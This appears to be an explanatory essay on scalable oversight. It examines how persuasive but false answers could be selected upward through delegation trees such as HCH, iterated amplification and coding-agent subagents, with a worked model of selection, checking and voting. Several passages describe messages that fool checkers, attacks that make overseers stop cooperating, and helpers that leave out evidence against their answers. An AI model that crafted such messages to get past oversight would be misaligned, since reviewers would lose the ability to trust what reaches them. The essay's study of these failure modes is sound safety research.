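# How persuasive but false answers can spread through deep delegation trees

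## Delegation trees and the ways errors grow in them

A delegation tree is a way to answer a question that is too big for one person or AI system. Whoever receives the question splits it into subquestions and gives each to a helper, who may split it again. The answers then pass back up the tree until a single answer reaches the top. Large organisations have long worked roughly this way. AI safety researchers became interested in delegation trees because such trees might let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check alone. However, at each level somebody reads several answers and passes on one. If these choices favour persuasive answers over correct ones, false answers could become more common at each level, even though every helper is honest.

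### A question about a long report

Suppose a town owns an old dam, and its engineers have delivered a 270-page report on the dam's condition. The mayor has one afternoon to find out the dam's most serious weakness, so she gives ninety pages to each of three readers. Each reader, equally short of time, divides those pages equally among three more people. These nine people read the actual report, and each sends up a short note on the worst problem in their thirty pages. Each middle reader compares three notes and sends up one, and the mayor chooses among the last three.

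This tree has thirteen people and four merges. A merge happens when one node (a person here, but it could be a model) reads several answers from below and passes a single answer up. Some merges combine all the answers. If the mayor had asked what all the repairs would cost, each middle reader would have added up three figures. But the mayor asked for the most serious weakness, so at every merge the reader picks one of three notes and drops the others. Six of the nine notes never reach the mayor, who can't tell whether any of them was better than the three that did.

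### Why anyone would want one

Training an AI system requires someone who can tell good work from bad, and for some tasks nobody can. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network, which it calls "beyond human scale". The wider problem is called scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

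Iterated amplification, proposed in 2018, works in rounds. A human expert breaks a question into useful subquestions and gives them to several copies of the AI system being trained. The expert then uses the subanswers to answer the original question, and the system learns to predict in one step what the team would answer. In the next round, the expert consults copies of the improved system, so the team can answer slightly harder questions, and the system learns from those answers. At first, the copies answer at random, so the expert has to start the process by answering the easy questions alone.

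This procedure never lays out the full tree. Each round makes only one split, but the copies in round ten get their skill from round nine, which built on round eight, and so on. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the finished system approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the expert. The tree's depth comes from the successive rounds of training, which makes it harder to inspect than the mayor's tree. If a merge in an early round favoured a wrong answer, the system may have learned that answer, and there are no rejected notes to go back to.

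The method assumes that people can break a task into smaller pieces and can do the smallest pieces themselves. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates both assumptions with the example of defending a network of servers and routers. The person doing this must be able to see that the job breaks into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. They must also be able to do the smallest pieces, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

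The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues did not test either assumption. They used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program stood in for the human. The system never saw the correct answers, yet it learned almost as fast as one trained directly on them. This result is evidence about training, but it has little bearing on persuasion, because a program that adds two path lengths together is not affected by how well an answer is written.

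*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists which tasks split well as an open question. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the answer depends a good deal on how much the parts of a task depend on one another. With one of the two models they tested, a lone agent solved 77% of a set of command-line tasks, while three existing methods for dividing the work among agents solved between 67% and 71%. On a set of everyday assistant tasks, their own method for dividing the work scored 72, compared with 54 for the lone agent.

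Discussions of amplification often focus on an idealised version called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which every node of the tree is a copy of the same person. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Pace credits the idea to Paul Christiano, who imagined a man named Hugh with a machine that perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, which can consult further copies, and so on. Nobody could build such a machine, but HCH is useful to discuss because the helpers have no rival interests, which leaves only Hugh's own failings and those of the arrangement.

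### Where such trees exist today

Recursive summarisation has the same tree structure. A model summarises each section of a book, then keeps summarising the summaries until one page is left. The teams of AI agents that programmers now use also have this structure, with a main agent that hands parts of a job to subagents and reads what they send back.

These teams are common but shallow. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) examined 7,244 working sessions of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. In 563 of them, or 7.8%, the agent started at least one subagent, and no subagent started subagents of its own. About three in four times that an agent delegated, it started only one subagent at that point, so it often had no second report to compare with the first.

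Delegation trees are shallow partly by design. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, reports that Codex's command-line version has a depth limit and switches off an agent's delegation tools once it reaches that limit. Yuan and colleagues allowed only one level of subagents in their main tests, and when they relaxed the limit, more depth did not reliably help. Research systems may well go deeper than ordinary coding sessions. But for now, trees with many layers in which answers actually compete when they are merged are mostly theoretical, so much of the evidence on how they would behave has to come from other settings.

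### Chains and trees

One of those settings is the relay chain, in which each person or model receives one message, rewrites it, and sends it to the next, as in the children's game of telephone. If the mayor had used a relay chain, one reader would have summarised the report for a second, who would have shortened the summary for a third, and the mayor would have read the last version.

Each person in that line receives only one account, so a bad summary survives because there is no alternative. In the tree, a bad note survives only if a middle reader prefers it to two others and the mayor then does the same. An experiment in which messages decay along a relay chain is therefore good evidence about rewriting, but no evidence about whether readers prefer false accounts to competing ones. It is still relevant to trees because every path from the bottom to the top is a short relay chain, where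 the same rewriting errors can occur.

### Four ways errors grow

*Contamination* occurs when a final answer is wrong because one of the parts it depends on is wrong. For example, the mayor also asked for the total cost of repairs. If one of the nine readers drops a zero, the total is wrong even if the other eight figures are right. If each figure is right 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all nine are right only 63% of the time.

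Adding helpers does not fix this when each has a different part of the job. Rong He contrasts agent trees with the classic theory of unreliable circuits, in which a component's inputs are spare copies of the same signal and can correct one another. In the mayor's tree, only one person has read pages 61 to 90, so there is no second reading to correct a mistake about them.

According to the same paper, depth protects the top of the tree because an agent that reads ten summaries has fewer chances to absorb an error than one that reads a hundred raw findings. But the calculation uses the same error rate for a summary as for a single finding, which seems optimistic, since a summary of ten findings can inherit a mistake from any of them.

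Contamination, in which one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong, has clear signs. Correcting the bad figure and redoing the sum gives the right answer. Failures should become more common as the number of parts grows, and how convincing the bad part was should make no difference.

*Drift* is the change in a message caused by small losses or biases at each retelling. For example, a bottom reader writes that seepage at the east wall rose in the two wettest years. The middle reader shortens this to "seepage at the east wall has risen", and the mayor tells the council that the seepage is getting worse. Each edit is reasonable, and there is no rival version.

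Some drift is omission, which Rong He measured in records of AI research agents at work. When a web search returned exactly one result, the agent mentioned it in its next turn 57% of the time. After also allowing for instructions that a subagent misunderstands, Rong He estimates that each extra layer loses about 46% of the findings. Not all of that loss is damage, because it includes results the agent had no use for. The estimate also assumes that this one kind of step is typical of every layer.

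Drift does not require competition, so it should appear in a relay chain as readily as in a tree. Anyone who compares the successive versions should see the meaning change gradually.

*Herding* means following earlier people's choices instead of one's own evidence. The mayor's nine readers worked separately, but suppose they had written their notes one after another on a shared sheet. The first names the spillway gates. The second has found a cracked pier, but assumes the first reader saw something worse and also writes "gates". By the fifth reader the answer looks settled, and the mayor receives nine votes that contain only as much information as one or two.

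In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that once AI agents treat one another's outputs as evidence, repetition can build agreement without any new information. They propose a safeguard but do not measure how often this happens.

The main sign of herding is that the outcome depends on the order in which readers answer and whether they can see each other's answers. If the same readers answered separately, much of their agreement should disappear, and a different answer may win if a different reader goes first. Readers can also herd toward a correct first answer, so herding by itself doesn't favor false ones.

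An error grows by *selection* when it beats rival answers at merges. For example, a middle reader might receive notes from two writers. One correctly reports that seepage has slowly risen for six years while the drains below the wall have silted up. The other warns that the spillway gates will jam in the next big flood. The second writer has misread a table about gates the town scrapped long ago, but the note is short, alarming and easy to picture. The middle reader, who has seen neither writer's source pages, passes up the warning about the gates instead of the seepage report. The mayor then picks the gate warning for much the same reasons.

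The second note has memetic fitness, meaning that people are likely to pass it on whether or not it is true. The term comes from "meme", a word the biologist Richard Dawkins coined in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a piece of culture, such as a tune or a catchphrase, that spreads by imitation somewhat as a gene spreads by reproduction. True messages can have memetic fitness too, and selection helps when the truth is also the most convincing message available. Problems start when a false message is more convincing than the true one, and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that HCH would be exposed to this risk.

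Selection is the only one of the four that requires false answers to be chosen over true ones, so it is the hardest to demonstrate. An investigator has to find merges that received both a true answer and a false one, and show that the false one was passed up more often. A further check is to rewrite the false note in duller language without changing its content. If selection is at work, the note should then travel less far up the tree, whereas a dropped zero does the same harm however the note is worded.

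All of this requires a record of the answers that reached each merge, but most people who use such a tree would keep only the answer that came out. If the mayor files the winning note and throws away the other eight, nobody can tell later whether someone chose a wrong answer about the gates over the correct one or never received the correct one.

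## The argument that HCH selects for convincing messages

Paul Christiano noticed an early version of this danger. He wanted every copy in a group to be corrigible, by which he meant honest, forthcoming with useful information and willing to follow instructions. But he warned that the group as a whole might not be corrigible even if every member was, partly because the group puts selection pressure on the patterns of thought and behaviour that pass through it. The patterns that survive might come to act like agents with goals that no member shares.

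Christiano treated this as an aside. He thought two techniques he was already working on, reliability amplification and security amplification, would probably deal with it. He also found the problem confusing and thought researchers lacked the tools to analyse it.

Wentworth's argument requires only that messages be catchy, not that they have goals. He made it in 2022, in an online discussion of his post attacking the idea of splitting hard problems among helpers. Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, couldn't see how selection would do harm in a tree where everyone was trying to help, and asked for an example.

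### Wentworth's example

Even when everyone is honestly doing their best, a node deep in the tree can ignore its question and send back a message claiming that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. If the message has high memetic fitness, each node above passes it up. In a very large tree, many nodes will write messages like this. The messages compete at merges, so the one that reaches the top may have been selected from an exponentially large number of them.

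Suppose one of the mayor's nine readers stops looking for the worst problem in her thirty pages and writes that the mayor must evacuate the valley tonight. The middle reader thinks this is probably wrong, but if he drops the note and the dam fails, people will die, so he passes it up. His choice is reasonable, and it shows how a message can travel a long way without convincing anyone that it is likely to be true.

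How often people would write such messages is an empirical question. Wentworth assumes they would do so a nontrivial fraction of the time but gives no figure. Even if such messages are rare, a large tree can produce many of them. If every node consults three others, there are 59,049 nodes ten layers down, and if one in a thousand of those writes an urgent message to the top, that layer produces about 59 messages. The mayor, with only nine readers, would probably never see one.

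Selection also requires the messages to compete. A merge that only adds up repair costs would drop an urgent warning, because the warning has no obvious place in the sum. Designers have some control over whether messages compete, because they can tell nodes what kind of answer to return. But they can't turn every hard question into a sum, and they might not want to forbid warnings altogether.

The most important assumption is that a message's fitness is at least partly separate from its truth. If readers reliably preferred true messages, a larger tree would give better answers. Wentworth's argument requires only that the most convincing messages out of a very large number be false often enough to matter, even if false messages aren't more convincing on average. Whether the most convincing messages are false that often is also an empirical question.

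Wentworth also assumes, without saying so, that whatever makes a message convincing survives being passed on. If the middle reader shortens the evacuation note to "one reader is worried about flooding", the note loses its urgency and has no advantage when it reaches the mayor. Selection in biology has the same requirement, since a useful trait spreads only if offspring inherit it. HCH may meet this requirement better than an ordinary organisation would. Every node is the same person, so a phrase that one copy thought worth keeping will probably seem worth keeping to the next.

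The comparison with evolution is limited because each message makes a single trip up the tree, and winning messages don't return to the bottom to be improved. HCH is more like a knockout tournament, which can only find the most convincing message that somebody happened to write or edit on the way. Iterated amplification is closer to evolution because the system learns from the answers that won in earlier rounds and produces more like them. Wentworth doesn't supply the numbers needed to estimate how large the effect would be in either case.

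### Shared values and free labour

Dai objected that lessons from human organisations may not carry over to HCH. Real colleagues want different things, even when they all consciously mean to help, whereas copies of one person have the same values. Real colleagues are also expensive, while HCH has unlimited free labour and can always add another coordinator. Dai pointed to economic models of why firms exist, in which most inefficiency disappears if everyone has the same interests.

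Wentworth drew a different lesson from some of the same economics. Even people who share a goal have to work out whose contribution made a project succeed or fail, and he thought this was a major limit on how well groups work. Prices help because they carry information, as well as keeping selfish people in line.

Another participant supported him with a story about a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another to be honest about their exposure to covid, but they still spent hours each week negotiating rules. Then they agreed that anyone could do as they wished if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took. After that, they spent much less time negotiating.

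Dai accepted the story but thought it mattered less for HCH, where detailed, resource-intensive work is less of a problem. Dai also asked how experience with ordinary organisations, where everyone has some incentive to claim credit, could show what would happen without that incentive. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about twenty people where hardly anyone was trying to claim credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

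He then added that people tend to hide evidence against their own answers by reflex. They avoid tests they expect to fail, and when a prediction turns out wrong, they look for somebody else's subanswer to blame. Accurate copies of people would do the same. A message is usually more convincing without the evidence against it, so messages that leave it out would go further up the tree.

This seems to deserve more weight than the startups, because it explains how errors could gain an advantage even among people with identical values. Suppose the writer of the spillway note saw a footnote suggesting that the table of gates was out of date, but didn't mention the footnote because it seemed minor. She hasn't lied, and she wants exactly what the mayor wants, but her note is still more convincing than it should be.

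Unlimited labour is a better reply, since HCH could assign a hundred copies to check every alarming message. But a larger tree also produces more alarming messages, and all hundred checkers would be the same person reading the same argument. Dai also had little confidence in HCH, but thought Wentworth was too confident, or at least hadn't explained why shared values and unlimited labour would not be enough.

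### Whether careful copies would cope

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was more hopeful about splitting problems, doubted that the helpers would have all of these human habits. He pictured an AI system that does a task about as well as a person but without the other human desires. He admitted that producing such a system was probably the hard part.

Shah also argued that copies can use better procedures than a company can, because someone has to work out a protocol only once for all the copies, whereas a company must teach it to every employee. Wentworth accepted this and said that if so much depended on such protocols, people should be testing them on humans now.

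Shah and Wentworth disagreed more sharply about the effect of size. Shah noted that after 100 rounds of amplification, with two subquestions per agent, the process approximates an organisation of 2^100 agents, which could use strategies that no human organisation could attempt. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies' problems seem to get worse as the organisations grow.

Shah granted that selection could be a major problem, but he knew of no good real-world evidence that it was enough by itself to make teams of agents not worth having. This is a fair criticism of the original post, which relied heavily on an experiment by the research organisation Ought. In that experiment, people worked one after another on a programming puzzle, for a few minutes each, and left their notes in a shared document. According to one participant, the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating one another's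 work, until somebody ignored the document and solved the whole puzzle alone. Shah had predicted that the experiment would go badly. It is a poor result for splitting problems, but it isn't evidence of selection, because the experiment was a relay chain.

Another participant suggested that HCH is vulnerable mainly because its members rarely test anything against the outside world. Would a tree of people in laboratories still go badly wrong if they could run experiments on many of their subquestions?

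Wentworth imagined a tree of copies of himself. He expected them to politely refuse to work in such a bureaucracy. If they did take part but couldn't run experiments, he thought they would spend much of their effort on staying grounded. He would be a lot more optimistic if they could run experiments. He did not think selection in particular would cripple them, because they would be watching for it.

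This concession is substantial because it limits the argument to trees of unwary people. A tree of wary people might avoid the problem, though Wentworth wasn't confident about this. He suspected that most people believe an organisation of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are wrong. He was much more pessimistic about copies of almost anyone else.

A reader who has learned to distrust urgent messages will sometimes dismiss a true warning. And if every copy distrusts urgency, the messages that get through will be those that sound calm and careful, whether or not they are right.

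### Reliability amplification

Christiano's first remedy, reliability amplification, addresses random failures. He imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Reliability amplification would combine several copies of him into a group that fails on, say, only one day in a billion. Without something like this, contamination would make a large tree less reliable than its individual members.

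In the simplest version, three copies talk, and then each proposes an action. Each copy votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each copy independently goes bad with probability ε, the chance that at least two do is about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε is 1%.

In the more common case, only one copy is bad, and the two good ones have to recognise a good proposal more often than they would by chance. This is hard when a question has many good answers. In Christiano's example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't agree with one another, there may be no way to get the failure rate below 1%.

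The method also assumes that the three copies are about equally able. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could sway the discussion even though they outnumber it. This assumption is awkward for a tree that already favours persuasive answers, because the discussion gives the most convincing proposal another chance to win.

Voting does not help when the message itself causes the failure. If a clever argument convinces one copy of Christiano to sabotage the project, it will also convince ten copies, because they are the same person reading the same words. Their failures are not independent, so the calculation above no longer applies.

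### Security amplification

Security amplification, Christiano's answer to that second problem, aims to make a group harder to fool than any of its members. No member sees the whole of a difficult input. The members split it into pieces, and split those again, until each piece is too simple to contain an attack, by which Christiano means any series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating.

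This requires a measure of simplicity. Christiano's starting point is to ask somebody to make up a question at random, by any method they like that isn't actively malicious. If µ(Q) is the chance that they come up with the question Q, then the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

The less likely a question is to come up, the more complex it is. With base-2 logarithms, a question with a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up has a complexity of 10 bits.

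One of the methods is to think of a random question and pick one of its subquestions. Christiano supposes the person does this half the time. If every question has 16 subquestions, each question contributes 1/32 of its own probability to each of them. If only one question could lead to a given subquestion, the subquestion might be 32 times less likely than the original, and therefore more complex. But "When did the Spanish flu happen?" could come up while answering many questions, and once more than 32 equally likely questions lead to it, it is simpler than any of them. Splitting therefore simplifies a question if each piece leaves out enough information about where it came from, which here means about 5 bits, since 2^5 is 32.

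Let k₀ be the complexity of the pieces that are too simple to split further, and kᴬ the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If kᴬ is greater than k₀, the group can keep splitting until every piece is safe. Christiano hoped to repeat the process with groups made of groups, until nobody could feasibly find an attack. He was sure his definition of complexity was not the right one, and expected researchers could improve on it.

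People could test whether kᴬ is greater than k₀. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds, working full time, produces about 200,000 a year. Christiano thought that, with some cleverness, it would be easy to check whether 100 million (10^8) random questions contained an attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He felt fairly safe relying on there being no attack among 10^8 questions, but quite unsafe relying on there being none among 10^30.

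Shah's example has 2^100 agents, or about 10^30. This number is only loosely comparable to Christiano's measure, because messages in a tree are not random questions. But his measure also indicates how much selection it takes to find an attack, and a very large tree could supply a great deal of selection.

Most of this scheme deals with questions passed down the tree, whereas Wentworth's messages are answers passed back up. Christiano did consider arguments that are more convincing than they should be, and he proposed splitting up the judging as well. People would check small steps, such as whether a conclusion follows from two premises, instead of reading a whole argument and relying on intuition. Someone would then look at the list of steps and ask whether it should have persuaded anyone.

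Christiano worried that an argument might pass every such review. It would convince its reader, the record of how the reader judged it would also be convincing, and so would the record of every further review, so more splitting would never catch it. He found it hard to imagine a plainly wrong argument of this kind, and wasn't sure that anyone would be right to call such an argument unreasonable.

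The note about the spillway gates is a small example. The town scrapped the gates years ago, but reviewers will only find that out if they look at the dam or at the right page of the engineers' report. Without doing so, any number of them could confirm that old gates rust, that rusted gates jam, and that jammed gates could let a flood go over the top of the dam.

The approach also removes some abilities along with the risks. For example, a group whose members never see a whole sentence will translate French badly. One critic argued that a system built from safe parts can still be unsafe, because many harmless steps can add up to almost any computation, including one that an attacker wants. Members who see only fragments would also have trouble noticing this. Christiano later added a note that his method of splitting could not work on its own, though he still considered the basic approach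 plausible.

He also returned to the danger of selection within HCH. With 10^100 imagined people in the tree, memetic selection should be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans. He proposed a filtered version of HCH that, before releasing an answer, would look for the best argument that something was wrong with the record of each piece of work, then decide whether that argument was good enough to reject the record. It would do this three times and take a majority vote.

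Suppose a piece of work goes bad with probability ε, and each check involves k times as much work and so goes bad with probability kε. The chance that at least two of three checks go bad is then about 3k²ε². If ε is one in a million and k is 10, that chance is about three in ten billion. This estimate again assumes that the checks fail independently.

For inputs that reliably cause failure, Christiano hoped that a malicious process inside the tree would in some sense have to know how its attack works. If HCH can come to know whatever its parts know, it will discover the attack. This argument is much less reassuring about honest mistakes. The writer of the spillway note doesn't know that the gates are gone, so the filter has no hidden knowledge to find.

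### Attractors

The AI alignment researcher Charlie Steiner raised a similar worry. He suggested that messages in HCH would settle into attractors after passing through the same person many times. An attractor here is a set of messages where someone who receives one tends to send out another from the same set. For example, a person who reads a very sad message might write a sad reply, and the next reader might do the same.

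An attractor must be self-correcting, so that if a message strays a little from the pattern, the next person's natural way of thinking brings it back. Steiner concluded that a pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes viewers into copying it would make a terrible attractor, because one small copying error would ruin it. Lasting attractors would look like exaggerated forms of ordinary human nature. His candidates included ways of framing a problem, apparent solutions to the whole question, convincing arguments for working on something else, jokes too funny not to share, and seductive conspiracy theories.

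This argument changes what a designer should look for. A philosophy student had written a paper about hostile questions that might turn parts of HCH against the rest, and had imagined something like the flashing lights. Steiner replied that such inputs would probably not turn up unless a powerful adversary searched for them, whereas attractors can arise without one. The student agreed. The paper also discussed limiting message length, arguing that it is hard to change somebody's worldview in 280 characters. Another reader objected that the first 280 characters only have to make the recipient ask for more.

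Movement towards an attractor is a form of drift, but attractors could also strengthen selection by providing the inheritance that Wentworth's argument assumes. If people restore a message to its old shape at every retelling, it will be just as appealing when it reaches the next merge.

Steiner allowed that not all attractors are bad, since careful answers might encourage more careful answers. But he worried that the longest-lasting patterns would survive partly because of human weaknesses, and that this would lower the quality of the answers without anyone intending it. A person at the top who asked for every argument that might change their mind would be especially vulnerable.

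One reader replied that if a good enough imitation of human researchers would end up in some strange attractor, then human researchers are heading there too. Steiner agreed that people's ordinary thinking might have its own attractors, but he saw two differences. HCH is a psychological monoculture, with nobody of a different temperament to break the pattern, and its members pass each other very little information compared with what a person remembers from one day to the next. The reader thought that several different people could fill the tree, and that longer working periods would leave time to absorb earlier results.

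Steiner described his list of attractors as pure speculation. There may be a vast number of tiny attractors, in which case the idea predicts very little, or a tree might have to be extremely deep before messages settled into any of them. Steiner wondered whether anyone had data on how easily a mood passes from person to person in a game of telephone.

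## A model of how a false answer gains ground layer by layer

Wentworth gave no numbers, so we can't tell from his argument whether selection would matter after five layers of merging or only after five hundred. The simple arithmetic below helps, but its figures are illustrative and don't come from measurements of a real tree.

Suppose every answer is either true or false, and each merge picks one of several answers to the same question and passes it up unchanged. Let q be the share of answers at some layer that are false. Let w be the persuasive advantage of false answers, meaning how many times as likely a merge is to pick a given false answer as a given true one. If a merge receives one answer of each kind, it passes up the false one with probability w/(1+w), which is 50% when w is 1 and 60% when w is 1.5.

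### Two answers at a time

When each merge reads two answers, it can pass up a false one in two ways. Both answers may be false, which has probability q². Or just one may be false, which has probability 2q(1−q), and the reader may pick it. So the share of false answers one layer up is

q' = q² + 2q(1−q) · w/(1+w).

If w = 1.5 and 1% of the bottom answers are false, both answers at a merge are false 0.01% of the time. Exactly one is false 1.98% of the time, and the reader picks the false one in 60% of those cases, which adds 1.19%. The false share therefore rises from 1% to about 1.2% in one layer. It reaches 5.9% after ten layers and 29% after twenty, and false answers become the majority at the twenty-fifth layer.

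If w is 1, the formula reduces to q' = q, and the false share stays at 1% however deep the tree is. In this model, depth changes the false share only by applying the readers' bias again at each layer.

### More answers per merge

Now let each merge read b answers. While false answers are rare, a merge seldom receives more than one, and the chance that it receives one is about bq. That answer competes with b−1 true ones and wins with probability w/(w+b−1). Multiplying the two gives the growth factor, the number by which the false share multiplies at each layer:

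bw/(w+b−1).

With w = 1.5, the factor is 1.2 for pairs and about 1.29 for groups of three. As b becomes very large, the factor approaches w. In that limit, each layer multiplies the odds of a false answer by exactly w, for any q. With w = 1.5, odds of 1 to 99 become about 58 to 99, or 37%, after ten layers.

| Layers of merging | Two answers per merge | Three answers per merge | Very many answers per merge |
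|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 3.4% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 11% | 37% |
| 20 | 29% | 64% | 97% |

The mayor's tree has two layers of merges with three answers each, so selection of this strength would barely affect her. It would barely affect today's shallow teams of coding agents either.

For a fixed number of answers, a wide, shallow tree does better than the small merges the table seems to favor, because small merges need more layers to cover the same answers. A tree with 1,024 bottom answers needs ten layers of pairs, which takes the false share from 1% to 5.9%. Two layers of 32 answers each would take it to about 2.2%, and a single reader who saw all 1,024 would take it to 1.5%. This assumes that w stays the same, but somebody skimming a thousand answers may well fall for a catchy one more easily than somebody comparing two.

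### When the truth has the advantage

The same arithmetic works in favour of true answers if w is below 1. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, used it to design a knockout tournament. A language model writes many answers to a question, then compares them in pairs until one is left. Let p be the share of correct answers in one round, and s the chance that a comparison between a correct and an incorrect answer picks the correct one. They proved that the share in the next round is at least

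p + (2s−1)(p−p²).

This is the same formula for pairs, written for true answers instead of false ones, with s = 1/(1+w). If s is above one half for every such pair, the probability that the winner is correct approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows.

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a tournament among 64 answers from two models raised accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 45% to 55%. On the questions where the models' comparisons seemed to beat chance, accuracy rose from 55% to 80%. They expected smaller gains in subjects that depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, because a model that lacks the relevant fact may compare answers no better than chance, or even worse.

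So w depends on the question as well as the reader, and averaging over questions can hide this. Suppose half of the bottom answers to each of two questions are false, w is 1.5 for the first question and 2/3 for the second, and answers are merged in pairs. After ten layers, 89% of the answers to the first question are false, compared with 11% for the second. Averaged over both questions, the tree does exactly as well as a single helper, but it is consistently wrong about the first. Running it again would not reveal the problem, because it would usually give the same wrong answer.

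### Checking at every layer

Suppose someone checks each answer after every merge and, if it is false, replaces it with a true one with probability c. The false share then multiplies at each layer by the growth factor times (1−c), and it shrinks if that product is below 1. Solving for c gives

c > (b−1)(w−1)/(bw).

With w = 1.5, the check must catch more than one in six false answers when each merge reads two answers, and more than one in three when each reads very many. Catching half is always enough for pairs, because a false answer can at most double its share in one layer, however persuasive it is. Very large merges have no such limit, so with w = 10 the check would have to catch 90% of false answers.

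A check below the threshold still helps. With pairs and c at 10%, the false share grows by about 8% a layer at first but eventually levels off at 44% instead of approaching 100%.

Merges also make new mistakes. Suppose that at each layer, after the check, a small fraction e of the true answers become false. Writing g for the growth factor, the false share settles where new errors balance the ones the check removes:

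q = e / (1 − g(1−c)).

Let e be 0.1% and let each merge take two answers, with w still 1.5. If the check catches 30% of false answers, the false share settles at about 0.6%. If it catches 20%, which is just above the threshold, the share settles at about 2.5%. A designer who aims for the threshold has little margin, since a slightly more persuasive error or a slightly less thorough check would let false answers grow again.

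Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, measured how often language models approved answers to a maths problem after a user had pressed for a wrong solution. The models approved 21% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. If a rejected answer leads to a fresh attempt, one such check multiplies the odds of a false answer by 0.21/0.73, or about 0.28. In the many-answer limit, that would offset any w up to about 3.5.

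However, the checker may approve a false answer for the same reasons the merge did. Watts and Sokol found signs of this. When they treated all wrong answers as equally appealing, they estimated that each tenfold cut in failures would take as much work as producing 3.8 unchecked answers. The estimate rose to 9.9 when they allowed for checkers approving some wrong answers more often than others. Their proof that more checking eventually removes failures requires checkers to approve a good answer more often than any bad one. The note about the spillway gates could break that condition.

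### Errors that need no rivals

Contamination becomes more likely as an answer needs more parts. If an answer needs 1,000 parts and each is independently wrong 0.1% of the time, the chance that all are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the answer is wrong about 63% of the time. With the same 0.1% error rate at the bottom and w = 1.5, a tree that picks one answer from 1,024 through ten layers of pairs gives a false answer about 0.6% of the time. For trees of this size, combining many parts is far riskier than picking a winner, at least when nothing checks the parts.

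Drift depends on the number of retellings. Suppose a relay chain carries a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the dam still has spillway gates, and each person flips it by mistake 5% of the time. After two people, the message is right if neither or both of them flipped it, which happens 90.5% of the time. After n people, the chance that it is right is

½(1 + 0.9^n).

After ten people, the chance that the message is still correct is 67%, and it keeps falling towards 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. Selection can go further and make almost every answer false, but drift can do the same if the mistakes go only one way. If people sometimes turn "no gates" into "gates" but never the reverse, a true "no gates" survives ten people 60% of the time and eventually disappears. A tree that returns mostly false answers therefore doesn't prove that selection occurred.

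A general rule, the data processing inequality, puts a limit on relay chains. Let Y be the fact, C the source, and M a message whose writer saw only C. Then

I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, rewriting a message cannot add information about the fact. If "gates" and "no gates" were equally likely to begin with, the source holds one bit of information about the answer. The message contains about 0.71 bits after one person and 0.09 after ten.

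*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) gives an example of this loss. A user asked an AI system to create a task due "next Friday", which meant 8 December. In a two-agent version, one agent read the request and sent a second agent a form to act on. With one underlying model, the first agent worked out the right date but sent an empty form. With another, it entered 1 December, and the second agent had no way to notice the error. A single agent with access to the whole request throughout got the date right with both models.

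*The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 40 percentage points in chains of model calls where each call saw only the previous one's output. In some versions, the experimenters also gave a later call the original problem. The inequality does not rule out that call recovering what the chain lost, because the call no longer depends only on the previous call's output.

A team may still beat a single reader. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used the inequality to argue that messages between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the full context does. They also noted that a model may use a long context badly, in effect working from a damaged copy, and that a well-designed team may then recover more. *PACE* (2026) adds that the argument for a single agent assumes the same total amount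 of reasoning on both sides, and that teams can escape the limit when a task needs separate contexts or outside tools. The mayor can't read 270 pages in an afternoon, so for her the fair comparison is between nine summaries and a document she mostly hasn't read.

### Counting votes

Sometimes several helpers answer the same question and a merge can count their answers instead of judging how convincing they are. If each merge takes the majority of three independent answers, a false answer goes up only when at least two are false:

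q' = q³ + 3q²(1−q).

An error rate of 20% falls to 10.4% after one layer, 3.0% after two, and 0.27% after three. Depth helps here, but three layers need 27 people to answer one question.

*Sociophysics* (Galam, 2008) reviews similar models of politics, in which small groups elect representatives, who form new groups and elect others. With groups of three, whichever side starts below half disappears. A side with 43% support has almost none left after seven levels.

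Ties change this. In groups of four, Galam gave every two-two tie to the side already in power. The challengers then needed about 77% support at the bottom to win, and even with 69% they lost all support within six levels. In groups of two, they needed 100%. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of this field, describes a less extreme version in which a tied group adopts either opinion with some fixed probability. The two-answer merge applies that rule to groups of two, where every disagreement is a tie and the false answer wins with probability w/(1+w).

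Suppose the majority answer in each group moves up a layer, and persuasion decides only ties, which the false answer always wins. In groups of four, false answers still die out if fewer than about 23% of the bottom answers are false, because a lone false answer is outvoted three to one, however persuasive it is. In pairs, a lone false answer ties and therefore wins, so false answers take over from any starting share above zero.

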